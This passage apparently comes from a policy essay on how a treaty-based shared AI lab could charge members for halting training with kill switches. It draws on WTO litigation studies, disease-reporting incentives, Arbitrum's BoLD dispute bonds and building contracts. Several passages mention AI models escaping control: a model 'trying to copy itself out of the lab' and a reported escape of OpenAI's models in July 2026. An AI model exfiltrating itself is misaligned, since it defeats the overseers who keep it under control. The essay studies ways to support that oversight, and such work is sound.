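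Legal capacity is hard to measure, and earlier researchers estimated it from a country's income or the number of its delegates in Geneva. Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer (2009), in *Does legal capacity matter?*, instead sent every WTO member a survey about its professional staff, its organization at home and in Geneva, and its experience, and held more than three dozen interviews. None of the usual substitutes, including income per person, correlated strongly with the index they built from the survey answers. Poverty and a lack of experts are therefore less closely linked than the silencing argument suggests. A treaty that based discounts on income alone would miss some members that need help with a case and give discounts to some that don't.

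In a paper with the same main title, Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer (2008) applied such an index to 1,321 antidumping investigations by 17 members between 1995 and 2005, which targeted firms in 33 countries. (Antidumping duties are extra tariffs on goods that a government thinks foreign firms are selling too cheaply.) Members with more legal capacity were more likely to challenge the cases against them at the WTO, and industries were less likely to name them in a petition. The survey asked about involvement in litigation as well as staff, so if those answers went into the index, some of the first result may be circular. Countries that often go to court also tend to build up a legal staff. Neither problem explains as easily why industries were less likely to name these members in petitions.

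If the second result also applies to a shared lab, a member with its own experts may rarely need to halt the lab, because managers who expect it to notice a problem will take more care. A member without experts would lose both the protection of that extra care and its chance of winning a review.

Researchers disagree about whether fear of retaliation also keeps poor states from filing complaints. Guzman and Simmons compared two predictions about whom these states sue. If poor states fear retaliation, they should avoid complaints against powerful countries. If they lack staff and money, they should save what they have for complaints against rich countries, where winning is worth more. They found considerable support for the second prediction and none for the first. This need not contradict Bown, who studied whether a country joins a dispute at all. A government could be too dependent on a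 large trading partner to join most cases and still choose a rich opponent for the one case it has the staff and money to bring.

The ability to retaliate should matter less at a shared lab than at the WTO, because a kill switch works whether or not the other side cooperates. At the WTO, a winner whose opponent refuses to comply can ultimately only raise its own trade barriers, which does little harm to a large economy if the winner is small. The lack of staff is more likely to be a problem at both. Poor states rarely use the WTO's procedures even though they owe no damages if they lose, so abolishing the bond at a shared lab might not be enough to get poor members to raise concerns.

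### Why states hide outbreaks

A government that finds a new disease faces a choice closer to the one a state in a shared lab faces. Telling other countries protects them, but they may close their borders in response. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* describes how older rules required states to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of cholera, plague and yellow fever within 24 hours. Some states did not, citing the losses other countries had suffered after reporting.

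Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, model the decision to report an outbreak as a signaling game. A government has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak. If it reports, it may receive medical help but will probably face trade sanctions. If it keeps quiet, it may avoid the sanctions, but an epidemic becomes more likely. A member state with a secret intelligence report about the lab would be in a similar position, except that it would receive nothing comparable to medical aid for halting the lab.

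Meningitis in Africa provides the best test of whether penalties and rewards change what governments report. An outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, led Saudi Arabia to require pilgrims to be vaccinated. The vaccine cost USD 55, too much for many travelers, and the Saudi authorities reportedly focused on pilgrims from countries where the disease was common. A government that reported cases could therefore make the journey harder for its own citizens. In 1996, after another large outbreak, the WHO helped set up a program that rewarded reporting by giving subsidized vaccines to countries whose reported cases passed a threshold.

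*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) compared reports from 54 African countries before and after each policy change. It used measles as a control because neither policy gave governments a new reason to hide or report it. The figures below show how much the yearly trend in the share of countries reporting any cases changed, in percentage points, compared with the years before the Saudi rule.

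| Reports | Under the Saudi rule, 1989–1995 | With the vaccine program, 1997–2002 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Meningitis, all 54 countries | −5.0 | +6.2 |
| Measles, all 54 countries | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Meningitis relative to measles | −3.4 | +6.6 |
| Meningitis, countries with Muslim populations | −5.4 | +5.3 |
| Meningitis, other countries | −2.4 | +13.5 |

Five percentage points means that about three more countries stop reporting each year. The measles trends did not change significantly, which counts against a general decline in reporting. The fall after the Saudi rule is the weaker result because it is only marginally significant after accounting for measles reports. The comparison by religion is weaker still. Judging by the number of observations, the last row covers only six countries, and the difference between −5.4 and −2.4 is well within the margin of error.

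The countries that stopped reporting were mostly outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a long history of outbreaks. In the 1960s and 1970s, countries outside the belt had each reported about 300 cases a year, compared with nearly 1,400 for those inside it. Laxminarayan and colleagues think a country with few past cases could deny an outbreak and be believed, while one with many could not. The total number of reported cases did not fall significantly, which fits this explanation.

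Actual disease could have changed as well as reporting. But if pilgrims' vaccinations had prevented outbreaks, reports should have fallen inside the belt too, and they should have fallen after the later vaccine program began, when they in fact rose. The WHO also introduced a standard reporting method when the program began, but that would probably have helped most inside the belt, and reports rose more outside it. Laxminarayan and colleagues still caution that a study of this kind cannot prove cause and effect.

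Silence was most common where nobody could detect it, and this is the important point for a shared lab. A member that sees a danger in the lab's own records knows that others may see it too and may later blame it for keeping quiet. A member with a secret source has no such worry, and its silence harms the lab most. Laxminarayan and colleagues add that a country with little reason to report won't run an effective surveillance system. Similarly, a member that knows it could never afford a halt has little reason to hire people to look for danger.

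Governments also fail to report problems they don't know about. Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* uses data on how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 to try to separate unwillingness from inability, and finds that both delayed reports. Lack of capacity remains a large part of the problem. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, field epidemiologists described shortages of staff and diagnostic tests along with political and bureaucratic obstacles. Unwillingness and lack of capacity are both likely to affect a poor member of an AI lab, and lowering the charge would remove only the unwillingness.

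Ge's study suggests that a government's political distance from the United States also affects whether it reports an outbreak. In Ge's model, other countries respond to a severe outbreak with aid, border restrictions or both. Restricting a close partner hurts the country that imposes the restrictions, so close partners receive more aid and lighter restrictions. On a scale of integration from 0 to 1, a state at 0.2 faces restrictions four times as strong as a state at 0.8 and gets two thirds as much aid, so it has more reason to hide an outbreak.

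That reason weakened when WHO members revised the International Health Regulations. The revision let the WHO publish news of an outbreak without the government's consent, so a state that kept quiet might face the restrictions anyway. Ge counted the WHO's outbreak reports on 151 countries from 1996 to 2019 and measured each country's political distance from the United States by its votes at the United Nations. After the reform began, reports rose more for more distant countries. Each extra unit of distance went with an additional rise of about 8 percent in the simplest version of the analysis and 38 percent in the fullest. (These percentages apply to reports plus one, because three quarters of the yearly counts were zero.) Distance from China or Russia had no such effect.

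The size of the effect depends on the statistical model, and other explanations are possible. Ge found the same pattern after dropping reports that gave no sign of government cooperation, which suggests that the increase did not come only from the WHO publishing more on its own authority. The pattern also held after accounting for the number of outbreaks in an independent database, for democracy, and for a change in attitudes after the SARS epidemic of 2003. The reform also introduced new duties to report, and their effect is harder to separate from that of the WHO's new power to publish.

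Ge also found that during the Covid-19 pandemic, countries imposed stricter travel bans on states whose politics differed from their own, while economic and geographic distance mattered little. If lab members behave the same way, a member out of favor with Washington could suffer more for halting the lab than a close ally would, whatever the treaty says about bonds.

None of these studies measures a fixed, refundable charge, but they do support the claim that governments keep quiet when they expect a warning to hurt them. The meningitis figures suggest that governments speak up again when a warning brings a benefit. The evidence that poverty itself makes states silent is weaker. Few past cases, distance from the United States and a lack of lawyers each explain some of the silence, and a bond adjusted only for income would address none of them.

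### Asking before halting

The lab could let any member raise a concern with all the others, free of charge, without stopping the work. The others would then still hear much of what a poor member knows. This would do little to help a dishonest member, because raising a concern wouldn't delay its rivals.

But someone else would then have to order the halt. If the treaty charged members for every unfounded halt, only the United States would have a large enough stake to risk ordering one. Letting members ask questions for free therefore answers the silencing objection if the United States is willing to listen. It fails if the United States wants the work to continue. It could do harm if the concern is that the United States is about to seize the lab, which is the case Forethought designed the kill switches for, because asking would give the United States time to disable them.

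A poorer member's question may also get an inadequate answer. *Legal Capacity and Developing Country Performance in the Panel Stage* refers to some evidence that developing countries are less likely to win concessions in WTO consultations. Lab managers might similarly dismiss questions from a member that lacks the experts to challenge them.

The SARS epidemic shows how much time this can waste. According to Ge, the WHO received one of its first alerts about an outbreak in southern China on November 27, 2002. It asked the Chinese government for more information, but the government dismissed the request. When the WHO asked again on February 10, the government said the outbreak was under control. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) reports that in late February, a doctor from the region infected at least 16 other people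 on his floor during one night in a Hong Kong hotel. The WHO issued its first global alert on March 12, fifteen weeks after the November alert. By May there were 7,000 infections in 30 countries.

Whether a member should ask the lab before halting depends on how soon the harm could come and how reliable the lab's answer is. Take the halt that costs 10 and has a 5 percent chance of averting a harm of 1,000. Suppose the lab answers within two days and correctly clears 60 percent of false alarms. Asking first then saves an average of 5.7 units by avoiding needless halts. If the harm is equally likely to come on any day in the next month, waiting two days adds about 3.3 units of expected harm, so the member should ask first. If the harm is equally likely to come on any of the next ten days, waiting adds 10 units, and the member should halt at once. The two options break even when the harm could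 come at any time in the next seventeen days or so.

This assumes that the lab never wrongly reassures the member. If it does so for one real danger in ten, the break-even point moves from seventeen days to more than four months. A free question comes too late for a fast danger, such as a model that is already trying to copy itself out of the lab, and its usefulness for a slower danger depends on how accurate the answer is.

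Informal sources can reduce that dependence. *Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks* describes informal surveillance as an important way for news of outbreaks to get out, and as less likely to discourage governments from disclosing what they know. Reports from the lab's own engineers could inform a member that has no experts in the same way. A member that asked a clear question, got no answer by the deadline and then halted the lab would also have a stronger case, at least before a review body that judged whether the halt was reasonable.

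## Charges that a poor member could bear

A member that asks the lab a question and gets an unsatisfactory answer may still need to stop the work, and a flat bond makes that hard for a poor state. In the example with four members, any bond large enough to deter the rich member from halting on a pretext also deterred the poor member from halting sincerely. A treaty could scale the bond to each member's means, charge only for long halts, let members share the risk, or take away something other than money. Most of these have a working precedent, though not in AI.

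### Bonds scaled to means

The simplest change is to ask for a smaller bond from members that need their money more. Suppose the treaty divides a standard bond of 100 by each member's marginal value of money (λ). As before, a sincere member has a 40 percent chance of losing the bond, and a pretextual member has a 90 percent chance.

| Member | λ | Bond | Expected loss if sincere (gain of 100) | Expected loss if pretextual (gain of 60) |
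|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Poor | 5 | 20 | 40 | 90 |
| Average | 1 | 100 | 40 | 90 |
| Rich | 0.5 | 200 | 40 | 90 |

Under the scaled bond, every sincere member would again halt the lab and no pretextual member would, a result that no flat bond could achieve.

The calculation assumes that the poor member values the halt as the richer members do, at 100 if it is sincere and 60 if it is not. That is plausible when the gain is safety or a diplomatic advantage, but not when it is money. A payment of 60 from a foreign sponsor would be worth 300 to a government for which each dollar matters five times as much, far more than its expected loss of 90. The bond of 20 would deter such a government from halting the lab for a bribe only if the bribe were below 18.

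The United Nations already divides its budget among its members broadly by their capacity to pay. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets each state's share for 2025 to 2027, based on national income with allowances for debt and low income per person. No state pays less than 0.001 percent of the budget or more than 22 percent, and none of the least developed countries pays more than 0.01 percent. If the United States had to put up USD 660 million, the full bill in the 30-day example, the same proportions would give the following bonds.

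| State | Share of the UN budget | Bond |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 22% | USD 660 million |
| Germany | 5.692% | USD 171 million |
| New Zealand | 0.302% | USD 9.1 million |
| Bangladesh | 0.010% | USD 300,000 |
| Liberia | 0.001% | USD 30,000 |

The smallest bonds, at USD 30,000, are far too low, because the lab in the example loses that much in two minutes. A minimum of USD 5 million would be more sensible. It would take only 0.1 percent of the low-income member's annual budget, though a rich sponsor could still easily cover it.

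Finland has long scaled charges to means, including speeding fines for drivers who exceed the limit by more than 20 km/h. According to Payne and Kaila's *Income-Based Fines*, an offense that costs a low-income driver USD 250 can cost a rich one USD 100,000. Some evidence from the United States suggests that flat fines hurt poor people more. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Speed Trap or Poverty Trap?* describes research in which a USD 175 ticket caused poor drivers about as much financial distress as losing USD 950 of income. However, struggling households are a poor model for how charges would affect a state's finances.

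Scaled bonds are meant to make rich and poor members equally reluctant to bluff. An economist might object that a charge should match the harm, and a halt idles the same chips whichever member orders it. Harm would not justify scaled bonds, and Payne and Kaila rejected it as a justification for Finland's income-based speeding fines after finding that the harm from additional speeding falls as the offender's income rises. Even with scaled bonds, the lab's owners would still have to absorb most of the loss from a halt.

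It is less clear that scaled charges deter people in advance. Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, found that Finnish drivers do not keep their speed just below the point at which the fine jumps. Drivers whose fines were EUR 200 larger on average reoffended less, but the effect soon faded. If governments also responded only after being charged, the charge would come too late, since a member might only ever order one halt. But a government would have to read the bond's terms before providing it, whereas a driver may not know the rule or watch the speedometer closely.

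### Ceilings on what a member can owe

A treaty could also keep full liability for the daily loss but limit the total. The American injunction bond sets such a limit, and the UN scale has a maximum of 22 percent. The Joint Contracts Tribunal (2024), which publishes standard British building contracts, suggests in a footnote that the parties may want to agree on an overall cap on the contractor's liabilities.

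If charges were capped at 0.1 percent of a member's annual budget, the low-income member could owe at most USD 5 million and the middle-sized one USD 500 million. The large member's cap would be USD 7 billion, so it would be liable for the whole USD 660 million. A cap also helps a poor member find a surety, since an insurer can price a limited risk much more easily than an unlimited one.

A ceiling, however, stops discouraging delay once a member reaches it. At USD 22 million a day, the low-income member would reach its limit in less than six hours. After that, another day would cost it only its ordinary 2 percent share, or USD 440,000, so it would have little financial reason to lift a halt it no longer needed. The treaty could reduce this problem by setting a separate ceiling for each week. A 30-day halt runs into a fifth week, so the low-income member could owe up to USD 25 million for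 it, or 0.5 percent of its budget.

### Dispute bonds in BoLD

Arbitrum One, a financial network, already charges people for causing delay, lets them share the charge, and repays those who prove right. It is built on top of Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public record of transactions that many independent computers maintain together. Arbitrum One is cheaper to use because it processes transactions itself, then posts compressed records of them to Ethereum along with claims about the results. Ethereum does not recompute the results, but anyone may dispute them, and users who want to move their money back to Ethereum have to wait until the time for disputes has passed. Since February 2025, a set of rules called BoLD has governed these disputes.

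About once an hour, a participant can post a claim about the latest results, which requires a bond of 3,600 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. Others then have about seven days to object by posting a rival claim with its own bond. To find the exact step where their calculations diverge, the two sides compare results at the halfway point, set aside the half on which they agree, and repeat. A calculation may have as many as 2^69 steps (about 590 quintillion), but 69 halvings reduce the dispute to a single step, which Ethereum carries out to settle who was right. As the search narrows, both sides must add further bonds of 555 ETH and 79 ETH.

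A dispute can delay everyone's withdrawals by another week, and Arbitrum based the size of its bond on the cost of that delay. In October 2024, the network held about USD 3.4 billion that users might have wanted to withdraw. At 5 percent annual interest, an extra week would have cost them about USD 3.27 million. The 3,600 ETH bond was then worth about USD 9.2 million, so anyone who posted a false claim just to cause delay would have lost almost three times as much as the delay cost everyone else.

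That margin can disappear as the network grows. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) puts the assets at stake at about USD 10 billion. A week's delay on that sum costs USD 9.6 million, slightly more than the bond was worth at the earlier price of ETH. If a lab fixed its bond in advance, each purchase of chips would likewise raise the cost of a delay while the bond stayed the same.

The same method would also understate the cost of a halt, because it counts interest but not the value that chips lose while idle. At 5 percent interest, a 30-day delay in using USD 40 billion of hardware costs USD 164 million, only a quarter of the USD 660 million in depreciation.

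Arbitrum concedes that bonds this large may keep out small participants unless they can pool their money. Its *BoLD FAQ* explains how a pool works. Someone who spots a false claim sets up a pool for a particular rival claim. Other people check that rival claim by running the calculation on their own computers, and deposit money if they agree. Once the pool is full, anyone can post the claim. If it wins, all contributors can withdraw their deposits. A hundred people could cover the 3,600 ETH with 36 ETH each, and would have about 6.4 days to do it.

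Under BoLD, the contributors don't need to trust each other, though they would have under the system it replaced. Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024), in *BoLD*, explain that under the older rules, a saboteur could back the correct claim and then lose on purpose, so every honest participant had to put up a separate stake. Under BoLD, a claim commits its supporters to the whole history of the calculation, so there is only one correct reply at each step and any honest participant can take over from another.

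Honest participants get back their bonds and the transaction fees they paid to defend the correct claim. But the proposer loses the interest that 3,600 ETH would have earned. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing honest party service fees in Arbitrum BoLD* describes how the network compensates for this with a yearly payment of roughly 3 to 4 percent. Only one honest proposer can have a bond outstanding at any time, so at 3 percent the network never owes more than 108 ETH a year.

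Those who post additional bonds to defend the correct claim share 1 percent of what the losing side forfeits, and the rest goes to the network's treasury. If the winners received everything, an attacker could post a false claim from one account and the correct reply from another. The second account would collect what the first had lost, so the attacker could delay everybody's withdrawals at almost no cost.

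BoLD can require such high bonds because its disputes have a correct answer that anyone can compute. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* notes that the same inputs always produce the same result. An honest participant with enough money to see the dispute through should therefore always win. In the formula for a halt bond, the chance of winning (q) would be 1, and the expected loss, (1 − q)λB, would be zero however large the bond and however poor the participant. At a q of 0.99, the poor member in the halt example would accept a bond of 2,000, but at 0.6 it would accept only 50. Reviewers of a halt will make mistakes because no one can check whether the model would have escaped, and those mistakes make a large bond unaffordable for a poor member.

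Even when the answers are certain, honest participants have to lock up money, and *Fraud Proof Protocols* shows how to minimize the amount. Suppose an attacker has a budget T, each false claim requires a bond B, and answering one false claim costs P. The attacker can make T/B false claims, so an honest defender needs up to (T/B)P to answer them, plus B for its own bond. The total is lowest when B is the square root of TP. If T is 3 million ETH and P is 1.3 ETH, the best bond is about 2,000 ETH and the defender needs about 4,000. With a bond of 100, the defender would need 39,100, because the attacker could make 30,000 false claims. With a bond of 20,000, it would need slightly more than 20,000, nearly all of it for its own bond.

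A shared lab has less reason to set a high bond because it doesn't face thousands of anonymous attackers. Arbitrum made a similar judgment about Nova, a smaller network with about USD 46 million in assets. A bond of 3,600 ETH would have equalled a fifth of those assets at the October 2024 price, and a much smaller one would have made delay too cheap, so Arbitrum recommended keeping a list of approved participants instead. A shared lab already has such a list in its founders, who choose whom to admit later.

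### Free first days and shared bonds

BoLD's bond covers only the extra week that a dispute may cause. The first seven days of waiting are part of every withdrawal, and nobody pays for them. A lab treaty could similarly let a member halt the work for five days without a bond and require one only for an extension.

The free period would let the member test its suspicion before risking money. In the twenty-halt example, only 5 percent of sincere alarms concern a real danger. Suppose five days of tests clear four fifths of the false alarms and never clear a real one. Out of 100 alarms, 76 would end within the free period, and the member would ask to extend the other 24, of which 5 are real. Even under the unfounded standard, it would then lose a bond in 19 cases instead of 95. This may help a poor member more than a discount would.

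A dishonest member could also use the free days. If it expected to gain USD 100 million from a 30-day delay, accruing evenly, five free days would bring it about USD 17 million, while it paid its ordinary share of the cost, USD 2.2 million. Nine founders that each used five free days a year could idle the lab for 45 days, at a cost of USD 990 million. A single allowance of 15 days for the whole lab would cap the loss at USD 330 million, but one member could use it up before another needed it. A separate limit for each member is therefore safer, perhaps with no free days for some time after a member's halt is rejected.

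For the extension, members with the same concern could share the bond, as participants do under BoLD. Suppose the bond is 150, enough to deter both pretextual members in the four-member example. A sincere poor member cannot risk that much by itself. If it shares the bond with a sincere average member according to their means, it puts up 25 and its partner 125. Each then has an expected loss of 50 against a gain of 100, so both would go ahead.

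A treaty could also require at least one co-sponsor for any extension. In the example with nine independent founders, requiring two founders to agree would reduce the yearly chance of a needless extension from 37 percent to about 7 percent, but raise the chance of missing a real danger from 0.2 to 2 percent.

A member that has to find a partner can't really act alone. Its evidence may be too secret to share, or its likely partners may depend on the United States. Free days would give it time to look for one. If it found none, the treaty could still let it continue the halt by covering the whole bond itself, scaled to its means. Co-sponsors would then make a halt cheaper, but no member would need another's permission. This leaves some room for collusion, because a rich state could provide both the partner and the money.

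### A common fund

Members could pay into a fund that returns the bond when the review body rejects a halt but finds it reasonable. The fund would pay an equal sum to the lab, so that companies with shares but no vote would receive some compensation. Arbitrum's payments for lost interest are a partial precedent. They come from a common treasury, on the grounds that an honest proposer performs a service for everyone, but they go only to proposers whose claims were correct, whereas a halt fund would also pay for honest mistakes.

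Such a fund could make a flat bond work. Suppose it repays the bond for 80 percent of the sincere halts that the review body rejects, but also mistakenly for 10 percent of the pretextual ones. With a bond of 200, the sincere poor member's expected loss falls from 400 to 80. This is less than its gain of 100 from halting the lab, so it halts. The rich pretextual member's expected loss is 81, which is more than its gain of 60, so it does not. Any bond between about 148 and 250 separates the sincere members from the pretextual ones in the four-member example.

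This result depends on the fund recognizing which halts are reasonable. If it repaid half the bond whether or not a halt was reasonable, the poor member would accept a bond of at most 100, while deterring the rich one would take at least 267. The original problem would then return, because no single bond would work for both. The poor member would also need 200 units in cash at the start, even if it expected the fund to return them, but the fund could lend it the deposit.

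The fund would also need a lot of money, since one rejected but reasonable 30-day halt could cost USD 660 million if the fund covered the full loss. If Forethought's nine founders split that in proportion to their UN shares, the United States would pay about USD 308 million and New Zealand about USD 4 million, well below the USD 13 million New Zealand would pay with a 2 percent stake. Members would also have to pay for such a halt if they split its cost by stake, but a fund collects the money before they have a particular halt to argue about.

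### Rewards for upheld halts

Every design so far reduces what a sincere member may lose. A reward would instead increase what it may gain.

With a flat bond of 145 and a reward of 70 for each upheld halt, the sincere poor member would have a 60 percent chance of the reward. Each unit matters five times as much to this member, so the reward would raise its expected gain from 100 to 310, more than its expected loss of 290. The rich pretextual member would expect only 3.5 from the reward and would still not call a halt. In this example, the reward makes a halt worthwhile for the sincere poor member without attracting dishonest members, though the poor member still has to raise the deposit.

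Rewards can also pay for later deposits. In *BATTLE for Bitcoin (2025)*, a proposal for settling disputes on another blockchain, an honest participant uses its winnings from one round of disputes to fund the bonds for the next. This lets it take on roughly twice as many opponents each round and defeat a thousand in about ten rounds, without adding more of its own money. A poor member whose halt was upheld could likewise put the reward toward its next bond. It would still have to pay for the first bond, and it may be years before another danger gives it reason to post a second.

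Large rewards tempt members to manufacture danger. A member could have someone on the lab's staff plant a fault, then order a halt, reveal the fault and collect the reward. Arbitrum limited its reward to 1 percent because of a similar trick. A lab could remove most of the temptation by paying only the member's costs, such as interest on the bond and outside experts' fees.

Rewards that small would not make up for a strict standard. In the twenty-halt example, a member with a 2 percent stake expected to lose 8.5 units per halt if it paid in full for every unfounded one. With a 5 percent chance of finding a danger, it would need a reward of more than 170 units for each danger found, or 17 times the cost of the halt, to offset that loss. Not charging for reasonable halts would be far cheaper.

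### Opening up finished work

Under building contracts, who pays for a precaution depends on what it reveals. Once a builder has covered a beam or a pipe, the owner's architect can check it only by having the builder open up the work, which takes time and may reveal nothing wrong. A version of the Joint Contracts Tribunal's 2024 contract drafted for the Ware Priory Lido, a swimming pool in England, lets the architect order this. The owner normally pays for the opening up and the repairs, but the builder pays if the work does not match the contract.

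American federal contracts have much the same rule. Under FAR's *Inspection of Construction* (1996), the government may have a contractor tear out finished work to examine it. The contractor pays for the examination and the rebuilding if the work has a material defect that is the fault of the contractor or a subcontractor. If the work meets the requirements, the government pays, and gives the contractor more time if the inspection delayed completion.

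These rules resemble the unfounded standard, because an owner who finds nothing pays even if it had good reasons to look. But the British contract is more lenient to the owner once someone has found a defect. The builder then has seven days to propose, at its own expense, how it will show that there are no similar failures elsewhere. If it proposes nothing, if the architect is dissatisfied with the proposal, or if waiting would be unsafe, the architect may order further inspections at no cost to the owner. The builder must comply at once but can object within ten days. If the architect doesn't withdraw or change the order, an independent person decides whether the order was reasonable in all the circumstances, and the owner pays only to the extent that it was not.

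A lab treaty could adopt the same two stages. A member that ordered a halt before any fault had been confirmed would post a modest bond. After a confirmed fault, halts to look for similar ones would cost it nothing extra unless the review body found them unreasonable. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 would have triggered such a rule. If it had happened at a shared lab, a small member could have stopped other training runs that used the same kind of closed environment without proving that each was dangerous.

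The comparison has limits. The owner of a building gets most of the benefit from an inspection and can fairly bear the risk of finding nothing, but a member with a 2 percent stake in a lab gets very little of the benefit. Opening a wall also usually shows clearly whether there is a fault, while testing a model may not. The second stage is more useful for a lab because it starts from a fault that everyone can already see, and the only thing left to decide is whether the next check is reasonable.

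### Losing rights instead of money

Under Arbitrum's original dispute system, according to Alvarez and colleagues, a participant that lost a single dispute forfeited both its stake and its right to take part in any others. The test-ban treaty likewise allows its council to suspend a state's right to request inspections if the state makes an abusive request. A lab treaty could suspend a member's right to halt for, say, two years. This would spare a poor member from having to raise cash without letting a rich one pay to avoid the penalty.

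The Arbitrum rule failed to stop determined attackers. One attacker with many accounts could have them dispute each other and deliberately lose, one after another, as slowly as possible. Each account added about two dispute periods to everybody's wait. A state cannot create more states in this way, but several states might have the same backer. If eight small founders each ordered one 30-day halt in turn, they could stop the lab for 240 days before they had all lost the right to order halts. The treaty could require a co-sponsor for any halt that soon follows a rejected one, which would break up the sequence unless the members cooperated openly.

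Suspension also affects members unequally, but because of differences in voting power rather than wealth. A small founder would lose its only way to stop training, while the United States could still order a halt with its 52 percent of the votes. To affect both, the treaty would have to suspend something both value, such as early access to new models. Even that might not deter a government that wants a single delay just before its own companies release a rival product.

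The lab also loses something when it suspends an honest member, because that member stops watching for danger or can no longer act on what it sees. Under the unfounded standard, a sincere member in the twenty-halt example would have a 95 percent chance of being suspended after its first halt. Suspension therefore makes sense only for halts that the review body finds unreasonable or abusive.

### Charging only for abuse

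Arms-control treaties reserve their financial penalties for abusive requests. A lab could do the same and charge an abusive member the full USD 660 million. This rule best protects a poor member that makes an honest mistake, but it may seem ineffective because a review body will rarely be able to prove a bad motive.

The review body needs to prove abuse in only a small share of pretextual halts to deter them. A member with a 2 percent stake that gains USD 100 million from a pretextual halt keeps about USD 87 million after its ordinary share of the loss. A 14 percent chance of having to pay the whole bill is enough to make the halt unprofitable. Avoiding mistakes about honest members is harder. In the earlier dollar example, a sincere member with a 10 percent chance of being right expected a net gain of about USD 27 million. It would stay silent if it thought the review body would wrongly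 find abuse in more than about 5 percent of the sincere halts it rejected.

The body would have to catch about one pretext in seven while condemning fewer than one honest mistake in twenty. It might manage this by requiring strong evidence of pretext, such as a member's refusal to look at reassuring test results. A poor state might still be unable to pay USD 660 million, and then the threat of the bill would not deter it. A cap would make the penalty collectable but too small to stop a sponsor. Losing its rights may be a stronger penalty for a poor state than a debt it cannot pay.

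### Comparing the designs

The table rates each design on its own, using the examples above. A rich member can "buy" a halt if it is willing to pay the charge, directly or through another state. "Uncertainty" means the review body often cannot tell whether the danger was real.

| Design | Deters pretext | Open to poor members | Hard for rich members to buy | Workable under uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
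| Bond scaled to means | Yes, unless the gain is money | Yes | Directly, but not through a poor state | Yes, if the standard excuses most reasonable halts |
| Ceiling on liability | Weakly once a member reaches it | Yes, if it reflects their budget | No, if it is the same for everyone | Yes, because the worst loss is known |
| Free first days | Only for longer halts | Yes | No, but only for a few days | Yes, because tests come before the charge |
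| Bond shared by co-sponsors | Yes, unless they collude | Yes, if they find partners | Partly | Yes, if partners can see the evidence |
| Common fund | Yes, if it rarely repays pretexts | Yes, if it lends the deposit | Yes, with a large bond | Only if reviewers can recognize reasonable halts |
| Reward for upheld halts | Only alongside a large bond | Yes, if they can raise the deposit | Only alongside a large bond | Poorly, because most sincere halts may earn nothing |
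| Loss of rights | Yes, unless one delay is enough | Yes | Yes, except through several other states | Only if it spares reasonable halts |
| Payment only for abuse | Yes, if reviewers prove enough cases | Yes | Yes, if the charge is large and collectable | Yes, if false findings are rare |
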